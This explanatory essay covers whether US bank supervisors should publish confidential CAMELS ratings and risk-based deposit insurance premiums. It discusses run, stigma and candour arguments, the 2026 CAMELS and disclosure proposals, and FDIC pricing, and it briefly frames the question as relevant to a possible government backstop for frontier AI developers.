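# Confidential supervisory ratings and the stigma of publicly different premiums, from banks to frontier AI developers

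## Why a government's public judgment can harm the firm it describes

A government that insures private firms against disaster usually wants to charge the riskier ones more. It must judge how risky each firm is, then decide whether anyone besides the firm may see the rate. American bank regulators tell a bank's managers how they judge the bank and what it must pay, but the rules forbid the managers to disclose either. A government would face the same choice if it offered a backstop (a promise to pay losses above what private firms and insurers can bear) to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

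A bank supervisor is a public agency that inspects banks and can order them to change their practices. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) describes how this works in the United States. Examiners visit each bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for some small banks. They review its assets, operations and management, then give it a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Some of their information comes from the bank itself.

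Deposit insurance is a promise to repay depositors, up to a limit, if their bank fails. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) makes the promise and banks pay for it. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, the economists Diamond and Dybvig (1983) argued that one reason deposit insurers tend to be governments is that a government can raise taxes after a loss, while a private insurer has to hold reserves beforehand. They also noted that insurance can change the risks a bank's managers choose to take when outsiders cannot fully observe those risks.

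A risk-based premium is an insurance charge that rises with the insurer's estimate of the firm's risk. A hypothetical bank that pays on a base of $1 billion would owe $500,000 a year at a rate of 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and $2 million at 20. Publishing the bank's rate would therefore reveal roughly how risky the supervisor thinks it is.

Some harm to a badly graded firm is intended, because risky firms are supposed to find it harder to raise money. Goldstein and Sapra (2013) point out in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* that when a firm's secrets leak to competitors, the competitors gain the money the firm loses, so a government that cares about everyone has little reason to object. The arguments for secrecy therefore depend on losses that nobody else gains, or losses out of proportion to the risk.

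### Runs

A hypothetical bank owes 1 to each of its 100 depositors. Its loans will bring in 105 if the bank holds them until the borrowers repay, and 85 if it has to sell them all today. The bank is sound, because if all the depositors wait, each depositor gets 1 and the owners keep 5.

If some depositors leave early, the bank must sell loans that would have brought in about 1.24 later for every 1 it pays out today, so each departure uses up about 0.24 of the cushion of 5. The cushion covers 21 departures, but after the 22nd the bank can no longer repay everyone who stayed in full. If 50 leave, the other 50 share about 43, or 86 cents each. If all 100 try to withdraw at once, the first 85 in the queue are paid in full and the last 15 get nothing. A depositor who expects fewer than 22 others to leave should therefore stay, and one who expects 22 or more to leave should run, no matter how good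 she thinks the bank's loans are.

Diamond and Dybvig showed formally that calm and a run are both self-fulfilling, since each occurs if all depositors expect it. Almost anything that depositors commonly observe can tip them from one to the other, and the 1983 paper's examples include "a negative government forecast". Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, worked through a version in which 25 of 100 depositors need their money early. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and 1.813 to anyone who waits, so a patient depositor should wait unless she expects more than about 56% of depositors to withdraw, well above the 25% who need to. Diamond concluded that a run needs a trigger that nearly everyone sees and believes others see. A newspaper story would be enough, even one that many readers know to be inaccurate, because those readers may expect the rest to act on it.

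A published government grade fits that description better than most newspaper stories do. Suppose the supervisor gave the hypothetical bank a rating of 4 by clerical error, and every depositor privately knew it was an error. Each depositor would still have to consider whether 22 of the others would withdraw their money.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how much extra weight people give a signal because it is public. Each person in their model wants to match both the facts and what everyone else does, and a number r between 0 and 1 measures the strength of the second aim. Each has a private estimate with precision β (one divided by the variance of its error), and all see the same public signal with precision α. People who cared only about the facts would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, people in the model give it a larger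 weight, α/(α + β(1 − r)). The extra weight is rational because the public signal also helps each person predict what the others will do.

Whether this does damage depends on how accurate the grade is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that creditors' private estimates have an error variance of 1, that a public grade has an error variance of 5, and that r is 0.8. Based on accuracy alone, creditors would give the grade one-sixth of the weight, which would cut their average squared error from 1 to 0.83. Their wish to match others raises the weight to one half and the error to 1.5, so they would judge better without the grade. If the grade were as accurate as the private estimates, creditors would still give it too much weight, but their error would be 0.72, lower than without the grade.

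Svensson (2006), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model, properly read, favours openness except in very special circumstances. Morris, Shin and Tong, in a rejoinder with the same title, accepted that the size of the effect was now open to debate. Examiners who have read a bank's loan files probably know more than its depositors, which supports Svensson's view. But a grade can be a year old, and an old grade on a fast-changing bank is the kind of noisy signal that does harm in the model.

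Some evidence suggests that publishing a judgment has an effect apart from its content. Until 1998, lenders in Argentina could look up a borrower in the public credit registry only if the borrower owed more than $200,000 in total. The registry then dropped the threshold and opened the records of about 540,000 smaller borrowers, including bad marks that individual lenders had given them in private. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied the change in *Public Information and Coordination*. A lender who had written a bad mark learned nothing from seeing it published, but as Goldstein and Sapra recount, such lenders still cut credit to those borrowers once the registry announced the change, apparently because they expected other lenders to pull back. The borrowers were mostly small and the setting was a developing country's loan market, so the size of the effect may not carry over to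 large banks, but their lenders also have reason to pull back if they expect others to.

Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to run. A fully insured depositor gets her 1 back whatever the other 99 do, so she need not guess what they will do. The run argument therefore rests on creditors without full cover, such as people with deposits above the limit and investors in short-term debt. Goldstein and Sapra expect the worst overreaction at firms that use short-term money from many small creditors to pay for long-lived assets that are hard to sell. Such firms need not be banks. Diamond and Dybvig observed that any firm that has to keep renewing short-term bonds can face the same problem. If a company is funded by share capital instead, frightened shareholders can sell to one another at a lower price without taking money out of the company, though it may struggle to raise more.

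### Stigma

Stigma is the harm a firm suffers because others take a grade, charge or loan as a sign that it is weak or dangerous. It can occur without a run and without anyone making a mistake.

In an invented example, a government lending facility is open to 1,000 banks, of which 10% are weak. Weak banks borrow from it with probability 60% and sound banks with probability 5%, so 60 weak banks and 45 sound ones borrow. An outsider who learns only that a bank has borrowed should raise the chance that it is weak from 10% to 60/105, or about 57%.

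This label harms the 45 sound banks, which are also the banks that can most easily do without the loan. If their rate of use falls from 5% to 2%, only 18 of them still borrow, and the chance that a borrower is weak rises from 57% to 77%. At 1%, it is 87%. Each sound bank that stays away makes the label worse for those still borrowing. Eventually a loan is proof of weakness, so weak banks too will put off asking until they are desperate. This happens only if sound banks stop borrowing faster than weak ones do. If both groups halved their use, the chance would stay at 57%. Economists have tried to measure how strong this reluctance is in practice, using data on emergency lending from 1932 and from the years since 2007.

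Banks cannot decline a compulsory premium, so the premium itself does not cause this sort of self-selection. But self-selection returns if the government keeps rates secret and lets any bank reveal its own. Suppose five banks are worth 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60, and investors, unable to tell them apart, price each at the average of 80. The best bank reveals its rate, and its price rises to 100. The remaining four now average 75, so the bank worth 90 gains by revealing its rate too. The last three average 70, so the bank worth 80 does the same. The bank worth 70 then reveals its rate to avoid being priced at 65, and investors can identify the last bank because it has not disclosed. Prescott and Slivinski conclude that allowing banks to disclose has the same result as requiring them to. This explains why a bank may not advertise even a good rating, since investors could then identify the weak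 banks by their silence.

It is less clear that the bank worth 60 was wronged, since investors had been overpaying for it by 20. An accurate label mostly moves money to where it should have been. The stronger complaint about stigma is about what firms do to escape the label. Goldstein and Sapra describe a model by Gigler and colleagues in which managers choose between a project that is worth more in the long run and one that pays out sooner. Outsiders see the early cash but cannot tell which project produced it. When enough shareholders may want to sell soon, managers can choose the worse project because it looks better. Goldstein and Sapra worry that banks facing a published test would similarly sell assets at bad prices to pass it, and would learn over time how to prepare for it.

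### Candour

The third fear is a loss of candour, meaning that firms become less willing to tell their supervisor about problems it might not find alone.

Suppose a bank discovers unreported losses in its loan book. Early help from the supervisor is worth 4 to the bank, but it loses 20 if the public finds out. It will tell the supervisor if the chance of publicity is below one in five, because the expected loss is then less than 4. Under a secrecy rule with a 5% risk of a leak, the expected loss is 1, so the bank tells the supervisor. If the supervisor publishes whatever it learns, the bank would lose 20 by telling, so it keeps quiet.

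The calculation changes if examiners may find the hole anyway, but too late for help to be worth anything. Under full publication, the bank that confesses ends up at 4 − 20 = −16, and the bank that hides ends up at −20 times the chance of detection. The bank does better by hiding unless that chance is above 80%. Supervision could still work under publication, but the supervisor would have to inspect hard enough to raise the chance of detection above 80%, whereas under secrecy the bank would have reported the hole itself. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, finds in a formal model that disclosure makes the information more expensive to collect. The effect is worst for a bank in trouble, since a healthy bank has nothing to fear from the market's reaction.

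This argument is stronger the more the supervisor relies on what banks choose to tell it. The Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?* (2014) lists regulators' sources, which include the balance sheets and income statements that every bank must file each quarter, examinations, and stress tests (estimates of how a bank would fare in a severe slump). Although a bank can only shade a mandatory filing, it can withhold a loan officer's private doubts or the fact that its staff know a control system is broken. The argument supports secrecy for that kind of knowledge much more than for a number the supervisor could have calculated from the filings. As a partial solution, Goldstein and Sapra suggest publishing results for banks as a group, so that no single bank is harmed by what it told the supervisor.

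### Sharing a loss before anyone knows whose it is

Insurance works only while people don't know who will need it. Suppose one of two banks will lose 10, each is equally likely to be the one, and a bank fails if it loses more than 8. If they agree beforehand to split the loss, each loses 5 and both survive. If a supervisor announces which bank will take the loss before they sign, the other bank refuses to share it, and the bank with the loss fails. The total loss is still 10, and the only use for the information was to refuse an agreement that would have saved a bank.

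Public information can do harm by arriving before people have insured against what it reveals, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a community of cautious traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider "not to reveal" the future before they had traded. Advocates of secrecy tend to overlook his qualification that this result holds where people only exchange what they already have. Where people also decide what to produce, early public information lets them use resources better, and that gain may outweigh the lost insurance. This suggests that the effect of publishing a high premium depends on its cause. Publication might change a firm's behavior if behaving better would lower its rate, but it mainly destroys the chance to share the damage if the rate reflects bad luck that no one can now undo.

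Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, found that a supervisor can also disclose too little. In an invented example in the spirit of their model, three banks have assets worth 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7, and any bank below 1 collapses. Their average is 0.9, so pooling all three saves none of them, and if nobody can tell the banks apart, the strong one may fail too. If the supervisor identifies only the weakest, the other two average exactly 1 and can both survive by pooling. If it identifies all three, the bank at 0.9 also fails. If the third bank's assets were worth 1.2 instead of 0.7, disclosing nothing would save all three.

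*Stress Tests*, from Smith School of Business, draws on related research by Chaigneau to advise regulators to withhold individual banks' results in good times and release them when the system is under duress. But investors will learn this rule, so releasing the results will itself alarm them.

### The case for publishing

Market discipline is pressure on a firm from investors, creditors and customers who react to its risk. When they can see that a bank is taking big risks, they charge it more or lend it less, which limits the damage and may deter managers from taking those risks at all. The savings and loan crisis of the 1980s shows how costly it can be when outsiders lack this information. These American lenders had made long-term mortgages at fixed rates, while the rates they paid depositors rose. Their accounts carried the mortgages at original value, so the losses appeared slowly, through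 years of poor income. Goldstein and Sapra think that using market prices in the accounts would have exposed the problem much earlier and reduced the cost to the public. Their example concerns accounting, but keeping a supervisor's grade confidential also delays outsiders from learning about a bank's problems.

A premium and market discipline can also work against each other. Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to watch the bank, and the premium is meant to replace their watching. But when the premium is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it is right, and a dangerous bank that is charged too little has no reason to complain.

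The better argument for publicity may be that secrecy makes it easier for a supervisor to go easy on a failing bank, a practice known as forbearance. Supervisors have reasons to do this, because closing a bank is unpleasant and raises the question of why nobody acted before. Secrecy can even encourage forbearance where formal actions against banks are public, since a supervisor who wants to keep a bad grade hidden may put off the action that would reveal it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024), on a Columbia Law School site, complains that outsiders can hardly judge whether examinations are timely or robust. According to ABA Banking Journal, a trade magazine for American bankers, Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, proposed that regulators consider making large banks disclose significant findings, such as concerns about weak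 controls, along with management's own explanation. He did not go as far as proposing that grades be published.

The case of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after a run by mostly uninsured depositors, can be used to argue for or against disclosure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that if outsiders had known more, and earlier, about the bank's positions and uninsured deposits, they might have raised alarms that regulators were missing. But those same depositors were the people most likely to hear such an alarm, and it might only have brought the run forward. A central question in the dispute is whether an earlier run on a bank with smaller losses is better or worse than a later one.

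Prescott and Slivinski favour secrecy for routine examinations but concede that publicity may force a supervisor to act sooner. They suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails. Such an audit would protect candour better than immediate publication does, but it would come after the money had been lost.

### What evidence would settle it

A fall in a bank's share price on the day its grade is published is weak evidence of whether publicity helps or harms. Economists would measure the fall as an abnormal return, the part of the price change that general market movements do not explain. Supporters and opponents of publishing grades both expect a negative return after a bad grade, which supporters call discipline and opponents call stigma. The later share price and the bank's condition and conduct are better evidence. If the price recovers within weeks and the bank turns out to have been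 sound, investors overreacted. If the price stays down and the bank cuts its risks, publicity had its intended effect. No movement at all would suggest that investors already knew what the grade revealed, in which case keeping it secret would not have protected the bank.

Evidence about runs comes from withdrawals, particularly whether depositors withdraw uninsured money from banks whose bad grade later proves wrong, or from similar banks that got no bad grade. Stigma shows up in the price that sound firms will pay to avoid a label, for example by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate than the government facility charges. Evidence also comes from how supervisors behave once grades are public. They may downgrade weak banks earlier, which would support the accountability argument, or they may become reluctant to give bad grades at all.

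The effect on banks' candour is the hardest to test, because a problem that a bank never mentioned leaves no record until it causes serious trouble. The nearest substitute would be to compare how many problems banks reported themselves with how many examiners had to find, before and after a change in the disclosure rules, but that requires the confidential files. Outsiders have had to rely on the occasions when secrecy failed or a legislature reduced it.

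## CAMELS ratings and the rules that keep them secret

Supervisors rate more than 8,500 American banks, savings associations and credit unions on a single scale called CAMELS, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). The name comes from the six components that examiners assess. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. Asset quality depends mostly on whether borrowers will repay. Management covers how well the board and executives control risk. Earnings are the profits that support the bank and build up its capital. Liquidity is the bank's ability to find cash when people want it. Sensitivity to market risk is how much a change in interest rates or other prices could hurt the bank.

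Examiners grade each component from 1 to 5, then use their judgment rather than an average to give the bank a composite grade on the same scale. For example, a bank with five 1s and a 4 for management would average 1.5 but normally get a composite of 3, because a bank with a composite of 2 should generally have no component worse than a 3.

Federal and state regulators agree on common standards for examinations through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). The draft revision that FFIEC (2026) put out for comment in May describes the composite grades roughly as follows.

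| Composite | Condition of the bank | Supervisors' response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect | No cause for concern |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses at most | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Some concern, but failure appears unlikely | Closer supervision, perhaps with informal or formal enforcement action |
| 4 | Failure is a distinct possibility | Formal enforcement action in most cases |
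| 5 | Failure is highly probable | Constant attention; the bank needs outside help at once |

A drop from 2 to 3 can restrict both a bank and its parent company. According to the law firm Debevoise's briefing *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), a bank needs a 2 or better both overall and for management to count as "well managed". Its parent company needs that status to use its full powers to own other kinds of financial business. A worse rating also hinders acquisitions and some new branches, and raises the bank's deposit insurance premium.

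The FFIEC's draft cites a 2017 study by Kupiec and colleagues, who found that loans grew substantially more slowly at downgraded banks, after allowing for some other differences. Troubled banks would probably have cut their lending anyway, so the downgrade may not explain all of the slowdown. But a secret rating can evidently hurt a bank without any reaction from depositors or investors, so an estimate of the harm from making ratings public has to exclude this effect.

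A bank's directors, senior managers and supervisors see its ratings. According to Tahyar (2018), in *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, supervisors at first kept the ratings even from the banks they were rating.

### The 2026 revision

On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC announced the final version of its CAMELS revision, the first comprehensive one in 30 years (FFIEC 2026). It keeps the basic structure but ties the grades more closely to risks that would materially affect a bank's financial condition. The FFIEC can only recommend the new system, and each agency must still adopt it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, expects to issue its own proposal shortly. Its examiners will use the old system until the agency adopts a new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

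The regulators' May draft would drop the old system's instruction that examiners give the management grade "special consideration" when they set the composite. Banks had complained that the grade counted for too much, and the agencies' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that it had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years. The draft would also remove some of the factors examiners consider under management, including succession plans and how the bank responds to criticism from auditors and supervisors. To grade management 3 or worse, an examiner would generally have to show that poor risk management had created a "material financial risk". Unreliable reporting, a failure to safeguard assets or serious lawbreaking would also be grounds.

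The FFIEC's draft used the phrase "material financial risk" 38 times, by Morgan Lewis's count, and Debevoise noted that the draft never defined it. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reported that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected to the ambiguity. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, made the more basic objection that supervisors who examine management less closely will miss clear signs of future trouble. The FFIEC partly accepted this point in its draft, acknowledging that managers might neglect controls that no longer affect their rating and that the ratings could become less informative, though it thought this unlikely.

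The change could also reduce how much publishing the grades would reveal. Outsiders can already read about a bank's capital and earnings in its public filings, but they cannot see how its board responds to a warning. If grades come to depend more on financial condition, publishing them could do less good and less harm. The FFIEC promises transparency about the criteria for the grades, but the grades themselves stay confidential.

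### The law behind the secrecy

A federal criminal statute forbids bank examiners to disclose what they find. Tahyar points out that no statute explicitly forbids anyone else to do so. Bank managers are bound by regulations that the agencies have issued since the late 1960s, which treat an examination report as the agency's property even when it is in the bank's files. The agencies based this claim on a general law about government property. On their theory, a chief executive who published the bank's rating would commit a crime by misusing government property.

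The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to request federal records, exempts examination reports and anything related to them. Tahyar says the banking regulators wrote this wording themselves and that it covers much more than the reports. Another exemption protects privileged internal memoranda. Both exemptions let an agency refuse a request, but they don't prohibit a bank from disclosing information.

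In lawsuits, the agencies rely on the bank examination privilege, which judges developed so that examiners and bankers could talk frankly. It helps keep examination reports away from people who sue banks. The privilege protects examiners' opinions more than facts, and it is qualified, meaning a court can override it for good cause.

Tahyar, a lawyer at Davis Polk, a firm that advises large banks, concludes that many of the secrecy traditions lack a solid basis in federal law. She accepts that financial stability justifies some secrecy, but thinks much of it protects the regulators from scrutiny. She quotes the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who in 1966 accused the banking agencies of maintaining "systems of secret evidence, secret law, and secret policy".

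The OCC has since conceded part of the legal point. In August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference to criminal penalties from its disclosure rules (OCC, 2026). It said that the Justice Department, not the OCC, handles such prosecutions, and that recent court decisions make it doubtful when the department would bring one. In 2022, for example, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Blaszczak* that a health agency's confidential plans for its payment rates were not property under the same statute. Under the proposal, the OCC would claim to own a report only while it holds it, or to the extent that its rules restrict others from passing it on. The second basis is close to circular, since the agencies first used ownership to justify the restriction. The FDIC proposed no similar change on criminal penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates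 to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

The secrecy rules may hold in practice even if their legal basis is thin. A bank needs its supervisor's goodwill when it wants to expand, and under the old system its willingness to accept criticism counts towards its management grade. Tahyar notes that banks rarely appeal even ratings they dispute, so few are likely to volunteer as a test case for publishing them. Her objection also concerns who has the authority to impose secrecy, which Congress could settle with a short statute. Congress seems to have seen some use in publicity, since an existing provision lets the Comptroller disclose a national bank's examination if the bank's response to it is unsatisfactory.

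### When insurers asked for the ratings

Directors and officers liability insurance pays when someone sues a company's leaders over how they ran it. Bank failures tend to produce such lawsuits, so insurers want to know which banks are likely to fail. By early 2005, some insurers were requesting or requiring banks' CAMELS ratings before selling this cover.

In February 2005, the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS, which then regulated savings associations) issued the *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating*. It reminded banks that they could not reveal their ratings to insurers without permission. Banks were to point insurers to public sources instead, such as their quarterly financial reports, private credit ratings and any published enforcement orders. The agencies also asked the national association of state insurance regulators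 to help stop insurers from requesting the ratings.

The agencies based the advisory entirely on the law. The reports belonged to them, the regulations prohibited disclosure, and offenders might face criminal penalties. They did not argue that telling an insurer a bank's rating would cause a run. That would have been hard to show, because an underwriter has no deposit to withdraw and could have promised to keep the rating confidential. The better argument for the ban is that disclosure to insurers would soon have stopped being voluntary, because they would have treated a refusal as a sign of a poor rating.

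The ban also made it harder for insurers to match premiums to risk. Suppose two banks publish similar accounts and each wants $10 million of cover. Examiners know that one is well run, with a 1% chance of a claim for the full amount, and that the other has a 5% chance. Fair premiums would be $100,000 and $500,000. An insurer that cannot tell the banks apart has to charge each about $300,000, so the well-run bank overpays by $200,000 and the other underpays by the same amount. The FDIC uses the ratings to set its own premiums, but the government withholds them from private insurers of the same banks.

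### Who could see more under the 2026 proposals

In 2026 the FDIC and the OCC each proposed to let banks share more of their confidential supervisory information (examination reports, ratings and related correspondence). The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), published on 30 June, would loosen rules that the agency had not significantly revised for about 30 years. The OCC followed on 3 August, saying that its current rules give too much weight to confidentiality and get in the way of ordinary business, such as negotiating a merger. The table, based on the comparison in Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), lists the main recipients to whom a bank could disclose this information without prior approval.

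| Recipient | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated companies | Yes, with no confidentiality agreement | Yes, with no confidentiality agreement |
| Lawyers, auditors and other service providers | Yes, with a confidentiality agreement | Yes, if incorporated in the US and under a confidentiality agreement; the bank must keep a log |
| Candidates for senior executive posts | Once the bank has offered the job | During interviews, one candidate at a time, with the board's approval |
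| Possible merger partners | A limited number, with a confidentiality agreement | A limited number, in good-faith negotiations and with a confidentiality agreement |

The OCC would also let banks give information to trade associations and other non-profit bodies to produce anonymised statistics or to lobby for their members.

The public would still see almost nothing. Depositors, bondholders and small shareholders are on neither list, and people who receive information under a confidentiality agreement could not pass it on. The OCC expressly excludes a bank's customers and financial counterparties from its definition of a service provider. Liability insurers are also on neither list, so the answer they got in 2005 would seem to stand. The OCC also asked whether its safeguards would stop service providers from demanding a bank's confidential information as a condition of doing business. Insurers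 put much the same pressure on banks in 2005.

The OCC would stop withholding documents from the public once they are 25 years old, unless it had a good reason to keep them secret, and the FDIC would let banks disclose material of that age. Apart from this provision for old records, the OCC's claim that its proposal serves public accountability is rather weak, since most of the new recipients are the bank's own business partners.

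Wider private sharing could also create new signals about a bank's rating. If a buyer reads the bank's examination report and then drops the merger, investors may suspect that the rating is bad. They will often be wrong, because buyers abandon deals for many reasons. The OCC answers that buyers need the information so much that the present rules already tempt people to get around them.

Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October 2026. Neither agency had announced a final rule by early December, so banks generally still need permission.

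### What the ratings tell insiders, and for how long

Secrecy only matters if the ratings contain something that markets do not already know. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 1998) studied large American bank holding companies and found that supervisors and bond-rating agencies each knew things that the other had yet to learn. Supervisors were worse than the stock and bond markets at predicting how a company's performance would change, except when they had inspected it recently. The FFIEC's draft cites the paper for the value of clear ratings to a bank's managers, but the paper's findings are less favorable to supervisors than that suggests.

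DeYoung, Flannery, Lang and Sorescu (2001) studied the prices of subordinated bonds, whose holders are among the first creditors to lose money when a bank fails. They found that examinations produced information about a bank's safety that took several months to show up in bond prices. The FFIEC cites research by Correia and colleagues (2025) suggesting that ratings have been more informative about bank failures than balance-sheet measures alone. Together, these studies indicate that a fresh rating is worth knowing. They mostly concern large companies with traded securities, and the gap between what examiners and outsiders know is probably wider for a small bank whose shares hardly trade.

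A CAMELS rating soon becomes less informative as it ages. Cole and Gunther, economists who studied bank failures of the late 1980s and early 1990s, found that once a rating was more than about two quarters old, a statistical model using the bank's financial reports usually predicted its survival better than the rating did. In 1999, Hirtle and Lopez of the New York Fed estimated that an old rating still added something to public data for six to twelve quarters. The two results are compatible because a rating can predict less accurately than a good model and still slightly improve the model's predictions. But because examinations are 12 to 18 months apart, a published list of current ratings would always include many that had lost some of their predictive value.

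Outsiders can sometimes guess at a rating. Tahyar cites a study of the securities filings of 60 financial holding companies between 2005 and 2017. Nearly all said they were well capitalised, but many did not say whether they were well managed, a status that depends on the ratings. An investor might take that omission as a sign of a poor rating, but it could equally be due to legal caution.

### The official reasons for secrecy

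The OCC's August proposal gives the agency's current reasons for confidentiality. Disclosure could drive away customers, investors and business partners, and might even start a run. Banks might become reluctant to share information that would look bad in public, and supervisors might hold back criticism that banks need to hear.

The danger of runs applies to fewer banks than it might seem. Banks graded 4 or 5 usually face formal enforcement orders, which the agencies generally publish, so the public can often already identify the worst cases. Secrecy mainly hides the difference between a bank graded 1 or 2 and one graded 3 whose supervisor is dealing with it informally. By the FFIEC's definition, the bank graded 3 is unlikely to fail. A run on it would therefore be particularly wasteful, which is a fair argument for protecting that group but not a good one for keeping every rating secret.

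Leaks offer a little evidence. Tahyar lists several from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, including press reports of the CAMELS ratings of Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks. Depositors did not run on Wells Fargo, but they may well have assumed that the government would never let it fail. The example is therefore weak evidence that a smaller bank with many uninsured deposits would avoid a run.

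The loss of customers and partners is partly the market discipline that supporters of publication want. The OCC's concern is more convincing when a bank has fixed the problem since its last examination but must wait months for a new rating.

No published study appears to have directly measured how confidentiality affects candour between banks and examiners. The OCC's proposal treats the benefit to candour as something the agency knows from experience. Experienced examiners may be right, but they have never worked under a system with public ratings.

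The agencies at least act as if banks worry about exposure. In July 2026 they announced that examiners would review some highly sensitive material at the bank, without copying it to government computers, and they promised to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering a serious breach of its confidential information, according to a press release from FDIC (2026). These measures protect the bank's documents, but an agency could publish a grade while keeping the documents closed. Bankers would still have a motive to hide facts that might lower the grade, but they already have that motive when grades are secret, because a bank rated 3 loses money and freedom. Publishing the grade would strengthen the motive, though nobody knows by how much.

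If the 2026 proposals take effect, many more people will read supervisory findings, which could help to measure this. A sharp fall in the number of problems that banks themselves report would suggest that candour is as easily lost as officials fear, while no change would at least show that it survives a wider private audience. The OCC evidently expects it to survive, since it made the proposal.

The remaining worry is that examiners would be less frank, because a supervisor might hesitate to sign a downgrade that will be in the newspapers. That is plausible and would be a serious drawback, but secrecy does not guarantee tough grading, as Silicon Valley Bank's ratings show.

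### Whether to publish, and when

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure disclosed the bank's ratings. Examiners gave it a composite rating of 2 through 2021, while it grew very quickly. In August 2022 they lowered the composite to 3, largely because of weak governance and risk management. They began drafting an informal enforcement agreement but did not finish it. They also planned to lower the rating for sensitivity to market risk, the component most relevant to the bank's bond losses from rising interest rates. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, before they made that downgrade, and its liquidity rating was still a satisfactory 2.

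That record complicates the case for publishing ratings. Karen Petrou, a Washington analyst of bank policy, and writers at the Brookings Institution favor making them public, and the same proposal appears in the 2024 post about examination ratings on Columbia Law School's blog. Had the ratings been public, depositors would have read for years that Silicon Valley Bank was fundamentally sound. The downgrade would then have given them about seven months' warning, but the new grade still meant that failure appeared unlikely. Publishing the downgrade might have pushed the managers to raise capital while they still could, or it might have started the run in August.

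Delaying publication of a bank's rating by a few months would make the rating less accurate without making it harmless, since depositors would still take it as a comment on the bank's present condition. Morgan Lewis reports that some commenters on the FFIEC's draft suggested this compromise, with composite ratings published after 90 or 180 days. With a 90-day delay, the public would have learned of Silicon Valley Bank's downgrade in mid-November 2022; with a 180-day delay, in mid-February 2023, less than four weeks before the bank failed.

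The 2026 revision might have changed the bank's grade. Under the draft criteria, examiners could generally have marked down its management only by showing that poor controls had created a material financial risk. In hindsight, the controls had created such a risk, but the examiners would have had to argue this in the summer of 2022, when they still considered the bank's liquidity satisfactory.

A delay of several years looks more promising. If Hirtle and Lopez are right, a rating becomes almost useless for judging a bank's present condition within three years. Publishing ratings after five years would give depositors little reason to run, and researchers could check which examiners had spotted trouble and which had missed it while many of the people responsible were still at work. The fear of runs therefore cannot explain why the OCC and the FDIC chose 25 years. The OCC's case for the longer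 wait has to rest mainly on candour, and it says that after 25 years most of the people who took part in the conversations will have left.

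## Deposit insurance premiums that only the bank may know

For its first 60 years, the FDIC charged every bank the same rate at any given time, regardless of risk. Congress created the agency in 1933 and two years later set a permanent rate of one-twelfth of 1% of deposits, or about 8.3 basis points. After more than a thousand banks failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, Congress ordered the FDIC to charge riskier banks more, which it began doing in 1993.

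The 1993 premiums depended on a bank's capital and the composite rating its supervisors gave it. A well-capitalised bank paid 23 basis points if its rating was 1 or 2, 26 if it was 3, and 29 if it was 4 or 5. Anyone could work out a bank's capital from its public accounts, so a published premium would have revealed the rating almost exactly. From 1996 to 2006 more than nine in ten banks paid nothing, and paying any premium was usually a bad sign.

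### How the FDIC sets the rate now

Today's formulas use more inputs, which makes the rate harder to interpret. LegalFix's *§ 327.16*, a 2019 copy of the FDIC's pricing rule, sets out the method for established small banks, which are those with less than $10 billion of assets that have been insured for at least about five years. The calculation starts from the same fixed amount for each bank, then adds or subtracts an amount for each of seven financial ratios. More capital and higher profits lower the rate, while bad loans, repossessed property, rapid growth, a risky mix of loans and heavy use of brokered deposits (money that middlemen collect from savers) raise it. The ratios come from the financial reports that banks file every quarter.

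The eighth ingredient is a weighted average of the bank's CAMELS components. Capital and management count for 25% each, asset quality for 20%, and earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk for 10% each. A bank with a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else therefore averages 2.25. Each point on this average adds about 1.5 basis points to the rate, so straight 5s add only about 6 basis points more than straight 1s.

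The composite rating matters more, because it sets a floor and a ceiling on the bank's premium rate. If the formula produces a rate outside the bank's band, the bank pays the nearest limit. The table shows the bands in force since January 2023, in basis points and before some adjustments, alongside those that would follow from a cut the FDIC proposed in June 2026.

| Composite rating | Rate now | Rate under the proposal |
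|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 5 to 18 | 3 to 16 |
| 3 | 8 to 32 | 6 to 30 |
| 4 or 5 | 18 to 32 | 16 to 30 |

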